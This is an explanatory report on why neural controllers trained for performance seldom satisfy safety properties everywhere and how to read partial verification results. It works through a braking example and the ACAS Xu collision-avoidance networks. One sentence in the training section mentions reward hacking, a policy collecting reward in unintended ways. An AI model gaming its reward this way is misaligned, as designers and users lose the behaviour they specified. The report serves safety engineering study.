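# Why neural controllers trained for performance rarely satisfy a safety property everywhere, and how to read partial verification results

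## Neural controllers, formal properties and what training optimises

A neural controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that maps an observation to an action. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) studied a typical small controller that steers a wheeled robot. It takes in seven laser distance readings plus the direction and distance of a target, and outputs one of three moves: forward, left or right. Researchers have built similar networks to warn aircraft of collisions, drive cars and run parts of power grids. An algorithm produces the decision rule of such a controller by adjusting the network's numerical weights until the controller scores well, so nobody writes the rule by hand.

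A safety requirement for the same controller usually allows no exceptions, such as never driving forward into an obstacle when another direction is free. Formal verification, a branch of computer science that developed around chips and software, tries to prove whether such a requirement holds. For neural controllers, the result is often partial, meaning that the requirement holds in most of the situations it covers but fails or remains unproved in the rest.

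### What the network computes

The networks in question consist of layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early verification method for networks of practical size, write a whole layer as

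Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights and Bᵢ the list of biases. In a toy network from Amir and colleagues, the input (2, 3) gives the weighted sums (20, −7). ReLU turns these into (20, 0), and a last weighted sum yields the output 40. A controller that chooses among a few actions has one output per action and typically takes the action with the highest value.

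Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once we know which ReLUs are active, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and with n ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units to consider. Proofs take so much computation because of this number of combinations.

### What training rewards

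One way to train a controller is to have it imitate a reference, such as a human driver's recorded decisions or a large table of correct actions. The training algorithm minimises the average error over n examples,

L = (1/n) Σ error(N(xᵢ), aᵢ)

where N(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i and aᵢ the reference action.

The other common way is reinforcement learning, in which the controller acts, receives a numerical reward rₜ at each time step t, and changes its weights so as to collect more. The objective is

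J = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here E is the expected value over everything random, such as starting positions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

L and J are both averages. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that in reinforcement learning the controller's own actions determine which states it visits. A state it never visits contributes nothing to J, whatever the network would output there.

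### What a property claims

A formal property is a precise statement about a network's outputs over a set of inputs:

for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y

X is the set of inputs the property covers, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a navigating robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains the sensor readings for that situation and every reading that bounded sensor noise could produce from them. Y contains the outputs in which "left" or "right" scores higher than "forward".

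J is an average, while the property is a claim about every x in X, so a single counterexample makes it false. The property is fully satisfied if it holds on all of X, and partially satisfied if it holds on part of X and fails, or is undecided, on the rest.

J is a poor guide to whether a controller satisfies the property. Suppose two controllers differ only in states reached in one run out of 100,000, and the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and 100. Their values of J can differ by at most 100/100,000, or 0.001. Training estimates J from a limited number of noisy runs and will rarely detect a difference that small, yet one of the two controllers may satisfy the property and the other break it. Conversely, a robot that only turns left satisfies the obstacle property for every reading in X but never reaches a target.

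The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab) starts by observing that in many consequential domains, optimal performance is not enough to justify using an algorithm. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), also a survey, starts with the same problem in both reinforcement learning and imitation learning. A policy trained on a reward function can collect reward in ways the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking, and a policy trained by imitation can overfit its examples.

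How hard a property is to satisfy depends heavily on the size of X. A property about tiny disturbances around one sensor reading is much easier to satisfy than one about every situation with an obstacle on the right. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli worked with broad properties, which describe an agent's general behaviour and so need large input sets. They write that such properties are "rarely respected in the whole input domain".

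### Training with and without a condition

Unconstrained optimisation searches for the weights with the highest J, and constrained optimisation restricts that search to weights that meet a stated condition, in this case the property.

If requiring a property lowers the best achievable score, then any weights that maximise the score without that requirement must violate the property. If they satisfied it, they would still be allowed under the requirement, and the best achievable score would not drop.

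As a simple example, suppose a vehicle chooses only its speed u and receives the score −(u − 3)², which is highest at u = 3. A speed limit of 4 doesn't change the best speed, so unconstrained training satisfies the limit even though the score doesn't include it. If the limit is 2, the best permitted speed is 2, but a vehicle trained on the score alone breaks the limit, and better training only brings its speed closer to 3.

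This argument needs two qualifications. First, several sets of weights may tie for the highest J when only some of them satisfy the property, and the objective then doesn't favour the safe ones. Second, real training stops short of the optimum, so we can infer which way the objective pushes the weights but not where a particular run will end up.

Much of constrained reinforcement learning limits an expected value, such as the average number of collisions per run. Because this is also an average, a controller can meet the limit while violating the property on part of X. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe action leaves the problem unconstrained, and whether this is enough depends on the size of the penalty, as the braking controller in the next section shows.

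### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries either to prove that the property holds for all inputs or to find an input that violates it. Testing alone can find such an input but cannot prove that none exists. To cover all inputs, most verifiers compute bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds, they split the region and try again.

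The network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, is small enough to analyse by hand. For x up to 1, the second term is zero, so N(x) = x. For larger x, N(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of outputs is therefore [0, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that N(x) is at most 1.6.

The simplest bounding method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value of each term separately. For x in [0, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The difference can then be no lower than 0 − 1 and no higher than 2 − 0, which gives [−1, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.6, the bounds prove nothing. Neither do they show a violation, because no actual input produces the value 2. Cutting the input range into equal pieces helps:

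| Pieces | Bounds on each piece | Bounds overall | "N(x) is at most 1.6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | undecided |
| 2 | [0, 1] and [0, 2] | [0, 2] | undecided |
| 4 | [0, 0.5], [0.5, 1], [0.5, 1.5] and [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | holds |

After the first cut the left half is already proved, so a sensible verifier goes on splitting only the right half.

The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both contain x. To the right of 1, a piece of width w always gets the upper bound 1 + w. The statement "N(x) is at most 1" is true, but this method therefore leaves it undecided however many times we cut.

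Better methods keep track of x. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that carries linear formulas in the inputs through the network instead of numbers. On [1, 2] the two occurrences of x then cancel, and the bound is exactly 1. Katz and colleagues split on the state of a ReLU where necessary, without dividing the input range. In our example, ReLU(x − 1) is either inactive, in which case N(x) = x with x at most 1, or active, in which case N(x) = 1. These two cases prove that N(x) is at most 1, which interval bounds cannot prove however many times the input range is cut.

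Both kinds of splitting require much more computation as networks grow. Halving the range of each of nine inputs three times makes 8⁹ boxes, about 134 million. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. Verification is often faster in practice because many ReLUs never need a split.

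α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, took first place in the field's annual competition in 2026. It starts with a quick search for failures, then tries a single bounding pass on the whole problem. Only then does it split the problem into pieces, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out before it reaches an answer, it returns an inconclusive result.

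### Three outcomes and two meanings of SAT

A verifier's result takes one of three forms:

- holds: the verifier has proved the property for every input in X;
- violated: it has found a counterexample, a concrete input in X on which the property fails;
- undecided: it has neither a proof nor a counterexample when it stops.

A property may well be true when the result is undecided, so "undecided" is not a mild form of "violated". For example, "N(x) is at most 1.6" was true but undecided before the second round of cuts. Undecided results are also common enough to matter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a trial of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and ran out of time on 2,994, about 5%. For one of the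 six networks, it ran out of time on 14%.

Many papers report results as SAT ("satisfiable") or UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"), but the labels do not always mean the same thing. Corsi and colleagues used SAT when the property holds and UNSAT when it is violated. A year later, Amir and colleagues used the labels the other way round, although Corsi and Farinelli co-wrote both papers.

| Source | SAT | UNSAT |
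|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | property holds | property violated |
| Amir and colleagues | counterexample found, property violated | no counterexample exists, property holds |

In the second usage, SAT means that the property is violated, because people ask the verifier for a counterexample. To prove that the toy network's output is always below 7, Amir and colleagues ask for an input with an output of 7 or more. The verifier returns SAT with the input (0, 2), for which the output is 22. This is now the common convention, used by the competition and in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define the field's standard query language in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, where a query is satisfiable if some input meets all its conditions at once. To prove a claim about all inputs, users must first negate it by hand, a step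 that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists among the weaknesses of the language's first version.

The letter Y is similarly confusing. Marzari and colleagues define it as the set of unsafe outputs, but in their robot example they use it for the safe condition. This report always uses Y for the acceptable outputs, and "holds", "violated" and "undecided" instead of SAT and UNSAT.

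Even a property reported as "holds" can fail in the running program because of rounding errors. Roy and colleagues point out that many verifiers model the network with exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses rounded floating-point numbers. Earlier competitions tolerated small numerical deviations in counterexamples, so one verifier's proof and another's counterexample to the same property could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within X. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof.

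### One decision or the whole motion

All the properties so far are single-step properties, which concern one decision of the network regardless of what happens afterwards. A closed-loop property concerns the whole run that the controller and its environment produce together, in which each action changes the state and the new state gives the next observation. Marzari and colleagues' version for the navigating robot requires that no run beginning in an allowed starting state ever reaches a collision.

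Neither kind of property implies the other. Suppose a robot faces a wall at distance d, "forward" moves it 0.3 metres, and the single-step property is "stop whenever d is 0.2 metres or less". A controller that stops at exactly those distances and otherwise moves forward satisfies the property everywhere, but it drives into the wall from d = 0.25. A second controller moves forward when d is above 0.5, stops between 0.15 and 0.5, and moves forward again below 0.15. It violates the single-step property at d = 0.1. But if it starts a metre or more away, it always stops more than 0.2 metres from the wall, so it never reaches the distances where it violates the property.

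Closed-loop properties are usually the ones that people care about, and they are harder to prove. The verifier needs a model of the environment as well as the network. With a model f that gives the next state, the controlled system becomes one function,

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, N(sₜ))

and the task is to bound its reachable set, meaning all states that the system can enter from its allowed starting states. Exact calculation is generally out of reach, so tools enclose the states possible after one step in a slightly larger set, start the next step from that enclosure, and repeat. The excess accumulates, and over a long horizon the enclosure can overlap with a collision that no real run would ever reach.

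A verifier doesn't have to follow the motion step by step if it has a set of safe states that the system never leaves in a single step, because a run that begins in that set stays there forever. For the second robot, the set of all distances of at least 0.2 metres works. From above 0.5 metres, a forward move keeps the distance above 0.2, and from 0.2 to 0.5 metres the robot stands still. The verifier can check that no step leaves the set by using the same bounding and splitting as before, applied to f and N together. Finding the set is the hard part. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to describe it, and that network then needs verifying too.

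## A braking controller worked by hand

A vehicle drives towards an obstacle and has to stand still once it is close. Its controller's only input is the distance x to the obstacle, and its only output is a speed, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ideal speed is 0 for x up to 0.1 and 1 for anything further away. The property requires the speed to be 0 for every x in the interval X = [0, 0.1]. During training, all distances from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

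The ideal controller satisfies the property, so the task and the safety requirement don't conflict. The difficulty lies in the jump at 0.1. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, and the size of its weights limits how steeply it can rise, so a real controller has to climb from 0 to 1 along a ramp. Two ReLUs are enough for that:

N(x) = ReLU(x/d − b) − ReLU(x/d − b − 1)

The speed is 0 up to x = b·d, rises linearly to 1 over a width d, and then stays at 1. If no weight may exceed 50, the narrowest ramp has d = 0.02. With d fixed at that value, only b can be adjusted, which changes where the ramp starts.

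Let s be the share of the ramp that lies on the unsafe side of 0.1. The ramp then runs from 0.1 − s·d to 0.1 + (1 − s)·d, and the speed at x = 0.1 is s. No input in X produces a higher speed, so s is also the size of the worst violation. The property holds when s = 0.

### What the average error favours

Suppose training minimises the average squared difference between the controller's speed and the ideal speed. On the unsafe side of 0.1, the speed climbs from 0 to s when it should be 0. On the other side it falls short of 1, by 1 − s at first and by nothing at the end of the ramp. Integrating the squares gives

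L(s) = d·s³/3 + d·(1 − s)³/3

where the first term comes from unsafe speed and the second from needless caution. The slope of L is d·s² − d·(1 − s)², which is zero at s = 1/2. The best controller therefore puts half of its ramp on the unsafe side. It moves at half speed at x = 0.1, and it violates the property from 0.09 to 0.1, which is 10% of X.

The safe ramp, with s = 0, has a loss of d/3, four times the minimum of d/12. With d = 0.02 the two losses are 0.0067 and 0.0017, a tiny difference compared with the loss of 0.9 for a vehicle that never moves. Minimising L still leads away from the safe ramp, because no term in L offsets that difference.

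A steeper ramp doesn't solve the problem. With weights a hundred times larger, d shrinks to 0.0002 and the failing part of X to 0.1%. But the best s is still 1/2, so the vehicle moves at half speed at x = 0.1.

### Heavier weights on unsafe errors

An obvious remedy is to make unsafe errors count more. If they count w times as much, the loss becomes w·d·s³/3 + d·(1 − s)³/3. Its minimum is where w·s² = (1 − s)², which gives

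s = 1/(1 + √w)

No finite w makes this zero. For d = 0.02:

| Weight w | Speed at x = 0.1 | Share of X on which the property fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.091 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.2% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002% |

Because of the square root, making the weight 100 times larger reduces the failing share by a factor of about 10 at best. A verifier returns "violated" for every row.

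The best s is never zero because moving a small part s of the ramp across the line reduces the caution term by about d·s but adds only w·d·s³/3 to the unsafe-error term. For small enough s, the reduction is larger, however big w is. This doesn't depend on squaring the errors. If we instead add c times the average unsafe speed to the original loss, the extra term is c·d·s²/2 and the best s is 1/(2 + c), which is also never zero.

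Trained networks behave similarly. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) fitted a small network to 100 noisy points in one dimension and required that its output never fall as the input rises. The target curve slopes slightly downwards in the middle, so the data and the constraint conflict there. Over 100 runs without a penalty, the networks broke the constraint on 24% of the domain on average. Adding an averaged penalty, with a weight that rose during training up to a cap, cut this to 0.6%, but only 2 of the 100 runs had no violation at any of 10,000 test points.

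Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to drift. Once the network meets the constraint, the penalty has zero gradient, and further fitting to the data can make the network violate the constraint again. In another of their experiments, which had no data to fit, training with the same kind of penalty reached a solution without violations and stayed there. A network built so that its output can only rise had no violations in any run, but its mean error was 0.085 instead of 0.078.

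### A penalty on the worst violation

Now go back to the unweighted loss and add k·s, a penalty proportional to the highest speed anywhere in X. The slope of the total is

d·(2s − 1) + k

For k below d, the minimum is at s = (1 − k/d)/2. With d = 0.02 and k = 0.01, this gives s = 1/4, and the property fails on 5% of X. Once k reaches d, the slope is never negative for s ≥ 0, so s = 0 is optimal. A penalty of k = 0.02 is therefore enough to make s = 0 optimal, while a weight of ten billion on the averaged errors was not.

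Moving the first sliver of ramp across the line still saves about d·s, but now adds a penalty of k·s, which shrinks no faster than the saving does. Penalizing the worst violation is not enough by itself, because a penalty of k·s² does that too but leaves s = d/(2(d + k)), which is above zero for every finite k. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, likewise says that smooth penalties on expected cost, such as squares, generally need an infinite coefficient, and that only certain penalties with a kink work at a finite one. It adds that large coefficients make the gradient estimates noisier.

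An averaged penalty can still eliminate the failing region. If each failing input receives a fixed penalty c, however slight its violation, the average penalty is c·s·d, and c = 1 is enough to bring s to 0. But a small change in the network's output at a failing input usually leaves this penalty unchanged, so it provides no gradient. Designers who train by gradient therefore tend to use penalties that grow with the violation, and averaging those over a continuous range of inputs shrinks the failing region without eliminating it.

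Reinforcement learning does use fixed penalties for crashing. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses systems without randomness in which the controller receives a penalty p on reaching a failure state. It proves that above some finite p, every optimal controller avoids failure from every state where failure is still avoidable. The proof assumes that failure follows within T steps once it becomes unavoidable. The penalty it derives as sufficient contains the factor 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor, to offset the discounting of later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, this factor is about 194.

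The guarantee depends on demanding zero risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the designer tolerates a small risk of failure and the best permitted controller takes a risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal controller always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, the controller scores the same however often it takes the action. So no penalty reliably produces the 10% the designer wanted.

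*Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization* (Bigi and Tomassini, 2026) covers the general problem behind the k·s penalty, which is to minimise a function subject to one constraint for every point of a continuous set. The method replaces these constraints with a single one on the largest violation, and adds a multiple of that violation to the objective. A finite multiple is enough if the permitted parameter settings form a closed and bounded set and if, wherever a setting breaks the constraint or only just meets it, some small change lowers the largest violation. The method then converges towards settings that satisfy every constraint, although these may be only locally optimal.

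The second condition is hard to check for a large network. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each step requires searching the whole set for the worst point. In the braking example that point is always x = 0.1, but for a network with many inputs, finding it is itself a verification problem. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) describes the repair of trained networks as alternating between that search and retraining.

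### States that training seldom visits

With all distances equally likely, a tenth of the training examples fall inside X. Real controllers encounter dangerous states much less often. Suppose distances up to 0.1 are only p times as common as the others. In the loss, p then replaces w, and the best s is 1/(1 + √p). For p = 0.01 this is 0.91, and the property fails on 18% of X. Setting w = 100 to compensate only brings s back to 1/2.

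This calculation assumes that the training data contains rare states in their true proportion, which a finite run cannot guarantee. Take a region that the controller enters with probability 10⁻⁸ at each step, independently of earlier steps. The chance that 10⁷ steps of training miss it completely is

(1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁷) ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

It would take about 3 × 10⁸ steps to have a 95% chance of at least one visit. In a run without a visit, the measured loss doesn't include the term for unsafe errors, so w has no effect. A penalty on the worst violation fails in the same way if the algorithm searches for the worst case only among visited states.

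Researchers have measured failure rates low enough for this to matter. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues reported that a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training. At that rate, a test as long as the training run would produce about three falls. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.00036, or one in roughly 2,800 trials, for a controller of the four-legged robot Go2.

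The shortage gets worse as training progresses, because a better controller produces fewer failures to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes how the training data for a network that predicts danger then becomes almost entirely safe, and how the network's predictions for earlier kinds of failure can get worse. The paper proposes storing unsafe examples separately and making them a fixed share of every training batch.

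König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, compared score and safety in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The reward fully covers the safety constraint, because an episode ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. But none of the controllers with a near-maximal score passed verification for the full 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27. These controllers were decision trees, not neural networks. The verifier also overestimates the reachable set, so some of the reported violations may not be real.

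### Rewards derived from the specification

A designer can also build the reward from the property itself. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time, such as "reach the target and always stay 0.5 metres away from hazards". It assigns each run a number, called its robustness, whose sign shows whether the run satisfies the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative) and whose size shows by how much. For an "always" requirement, the robustness is the smallest margin at any moment, so it measures the worst case within a single run.

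Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, reward the controller at each step for the change in robustness and subtract a penalty for unsafe states. When we add up the rewards of a run, the intermediate robustness values cancel, and the total return is

G = U − c

Here U is the final robustness, scaled and discounted, minus the accumulated safety penalties, and c depends only on the starting state. U is never positive for a run that violates the requirement. Let U* be the highest value of U that any run can reach. Violating runs add nothing positive to the average of U, and satisfying runs add at most U* each, so

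probability of satisfaction ≥ E[U] / U*

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also prove a stronger result for systems in which chance affects neither the transitions nor when a run ends. If the controller has finitely many actions, runs have a limited length, and almost every starting state allows some run with positive U, then every controller that maximises the expected return satisfies the specification with probability 1. From each such start, the best run has positive U and no violating run does, so a controller that produced a violating run would not be maximising the return.

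This argument fails when outcomes are random, because the same action can then lead to both good and bad runs. Suppose controller A ends every run with U = 1. Controller B takes a riskier route that ends with U = 2 in 90% of runs and violates the requirement in the other 10%, with U just below 0. The averages are 1 for A and about 1.8 for B, so B scores higher despite its failures. With U* = 2, the bound guarantees satisfaction in about 90% of B's runs but only 50% of A's, even though all of A's runs satisfy the requirement. Robustness measures the worst moment of each run, but the return averages it over runs, so a large margin in one run can offset a violation in another.

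Researchers have long distinguished maximising expected robustness from maximising the probability of satisfaction. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) identified conditions under which the two objectives agree when the requirement is to eventually reach a goal. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) maximises the probability of satisfaction in random environments and reports expected robustness only as an extra measure. Controller A would score best under that objective. But the probability of satisfaction is also an average over runs, so rare violations barely lower it.

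### "Almost surely" and "at the optimum"

Even without randomness, the result on specification rewards guarantees less than the property requires. It holds "almost surely" over the distribution of starting states, so it doesn't cover starts with probability zero. For a continuous network, the concern is mainly whole regions that the starting distribution leaves out and no run enters, rather than isolated failing points, because a positive speed at one distance means a positive speed at nearby distances. Behavior in those regions doesn't affect the return, but the property still covers them, and the braking vehicle could end up in one if someone parks it close to a wall.

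The proof also applies to controllers that maximise the return exactly, and Krsmanović and Finkbeiner don't guarantee that training finds one. They trained controllers for two million steps to reach a target while avoiding hazards, with 20 runs per task. The controllers met the specification in 85% of test episodes on a grid and in 64% in a continuous space. In the continuous task, 8 of the 20 runs produced a controller that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, and 2 produced one that never succeeded. In these runs, the reward and the learning algorithm used slightly different discount factors. When the two factors were equal, so that the algorithm estimated the exact return used in the proof, the success rate in the continuous task fell from 64% to zero.

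With a worst-case penalty of k = 0.03, the exact optimum is s = 0, and any other s raises the objective by 0.01·s + 0.02·s². A training run that stops within 0.0001 of the minimum objective can therefore end with s = 0.0098. The property then fails on 0.2% of X, the same share as with averaged errors and a weight of 10,000.

A safety margin can compensate for this shortfall. If the penalty applies to speeds at all distances up to 0.1002 instead of 0.1, then in a run with the same shortfall the ramp still starts at 0.1 or beyond, and the property holds. The margin adds 0.0002, about 3%, to the loss of the safe ramp. But it has to be at least as large as the shortfall, and with a real network nobody knows how far from the optimum training has stopped. Checking whether the margin was large enough requires running a verifier on the trained network with the original limit of 0.1.

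## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype contained 45 small neural networks, which have been among the most popular test cases for verification since 2017. Like the braking controller, these networks imitate an existing ideal, in this case a large table of advice. But they have five inputs instead of one, so nobody can find their failures by hand.

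### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The system tracks one other aircraft, the intruder, and once a second gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship doesn't have to react. The other four are weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance ρ between the aircraft, in feet;
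- the direction θ of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading;
- the intruder's heading ψ, also relative to the ownship's heading;
- the speeds of the two aircraft;
- the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The original design looks up the scores of the five advisories in the table, which its designers computed from a probabilistic model of encounters. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, use a similar calculation for a related system. (Their first author is Sydney Katz. The first author of *Reluplex* is Guy Katz.) Written with costs instead of rewards, the calculation is

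Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next state. The minimum is over all advisories a′ available in s′. The cost is high for a near mid-air collision and low for an alert. The table minimises expected cost, so its advisories can allow a small risk of collision in return for fewer unnecessary alerts.

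The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Its designers first tried replacing it with a single network and then with 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs one score per advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and all 45 fit into 3 megabytes. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) notes that the developers chose many small networks because of hardware constraints, which also made the networks easier to verify.

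The networks were trained by regression to match the table's five scores for each input, minimising the average imitation error L. Training included no reward for avoiding collisions. A designer can penalise an error more heavily when it changes the preferred advisory, but as with the braking controller, heavier penalties don't guarantee that no such errors remain.

### Where the networks and the table disagree

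The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, so a small error can change the choice only where the two lowest scores are close. Let g be the gap between them in the table, and suppose that none of the network's scores is off by more than e. At worst, the network's score for the best advisory is too high by e and its score for another is too low by e, so a different advisory can have the lowest score only where g is at most 2e.

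The gap is zero wherever the table switches from one advisory to another, so wrong advisories are concentrated in a band around each switch. If e is 1 and the gap grows by 0.01 with every foot from the switch, the band extends 200 feet on either side.

Larger errors can occur elsewhere, because a low average error doesn't guarantee a small e.

The input encoding can also cause errors. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, θ jumps between −180 and 180 degrees. The encounter has hardly changed, but the network receives a value from the opposite end of the range, and its structure does not guarantee similar scores on both sides of the line.

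### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Guy Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex can't handle a ReLU directly, so Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It allows their values to violate the ReLU relation temporarily and corrects them as it searches for a solution.

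Their example is a network with one input x and two ReLUs, which receive x and −x. The output is the sum of the two. Reluplex has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which the output is between 0.5 and 1:

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. To keep the sum correct, the first ReLU must now put out 0.5, although its input is still 0.
3. Reluplex repairs this ReLU by raising its input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5.
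4. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and puts out 0, as it should. Everything agrees, and x = 0.5 is the answer.

In the experiments, Reluplex split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds were often tight enough to determine which case applied to each of the rest. This let it handle networks with 300 ReLUs, about ten times as large as earlier methods could. It used rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

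### The ten properties and the 2017 verdicts

Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Each covers a particular kind of encounter, and some apply to only one network.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, undecided on 4 |
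| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict doesn't have the worst score | 36 | holds on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship | Advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | holds |
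| 6 | Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | 1 | holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | undecided |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | holds |

Of the 171 pairs of a network and a property, the property holds for 130, is violated for 36, and was undecided for 5.

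Properties 3 and 4 account for 84 of the 130 successes, and both cover very few inputs. In property 3, the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and ψ is at least 3.10 radians, so the aircraft are almost exactly head-on. The ownship flies at at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at at least 960. These conditions cover about one part in 40 million of the networks' input domain by volume. Property 4 sets ψ to exactly 0, so it covers no volume and doesn't apply to an intruder whose heading differs from the ownship's by a thousandth of a radian.

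Property 8 covers about 0.1% of the domain and fails. Property 7 covers all of it, and Reluplex timed out on it. But the size of the region doesn't determine whether a property holds. Property 6 covers about 0.05% and holds, while property 2 covers about 0.02% and fails on almost every network.

Property 2 concerns an intruder at least 55,948 feet (17 kilometres) away that flies no faster than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. The network violates the property if it scores all four turns better than clear of conflict. Guy Katz and colleagues report that such violations were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory and property 2 applies only when the previous advisory was a turn. At the highest permitted speeds the aircraft could also meet within about 44 seconds, so continuing a turn isn't absurd, and the violations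 reflect a badly chosen property more than a dangerous network.

The violation of property 8 is a real error. The property applies to the network for τ = 100 seconds and a previous advisory of weak left, with the intruder behind the ownship on its right and flying in nearly the same direction. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory is neither clear of conflict nor weak left and differs from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

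### What current verifiers decide

Verifiers have since settled the undecided results. Reluplex needed about 50 hours to prove property 6 for one network and 11 hours to find the counterexample to property 8. Ladner and colleagues report that verifiers in the 2026 competition had 116 seconds for each network-property pair. Three verifiers settled every pair, and all three found that the property holds in 139 and is violated in 47. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

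Faster hardware explains part of this progress, because all three ran on graphics processors. But many of the questions are also easy by current standards. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 92 of the pairs.

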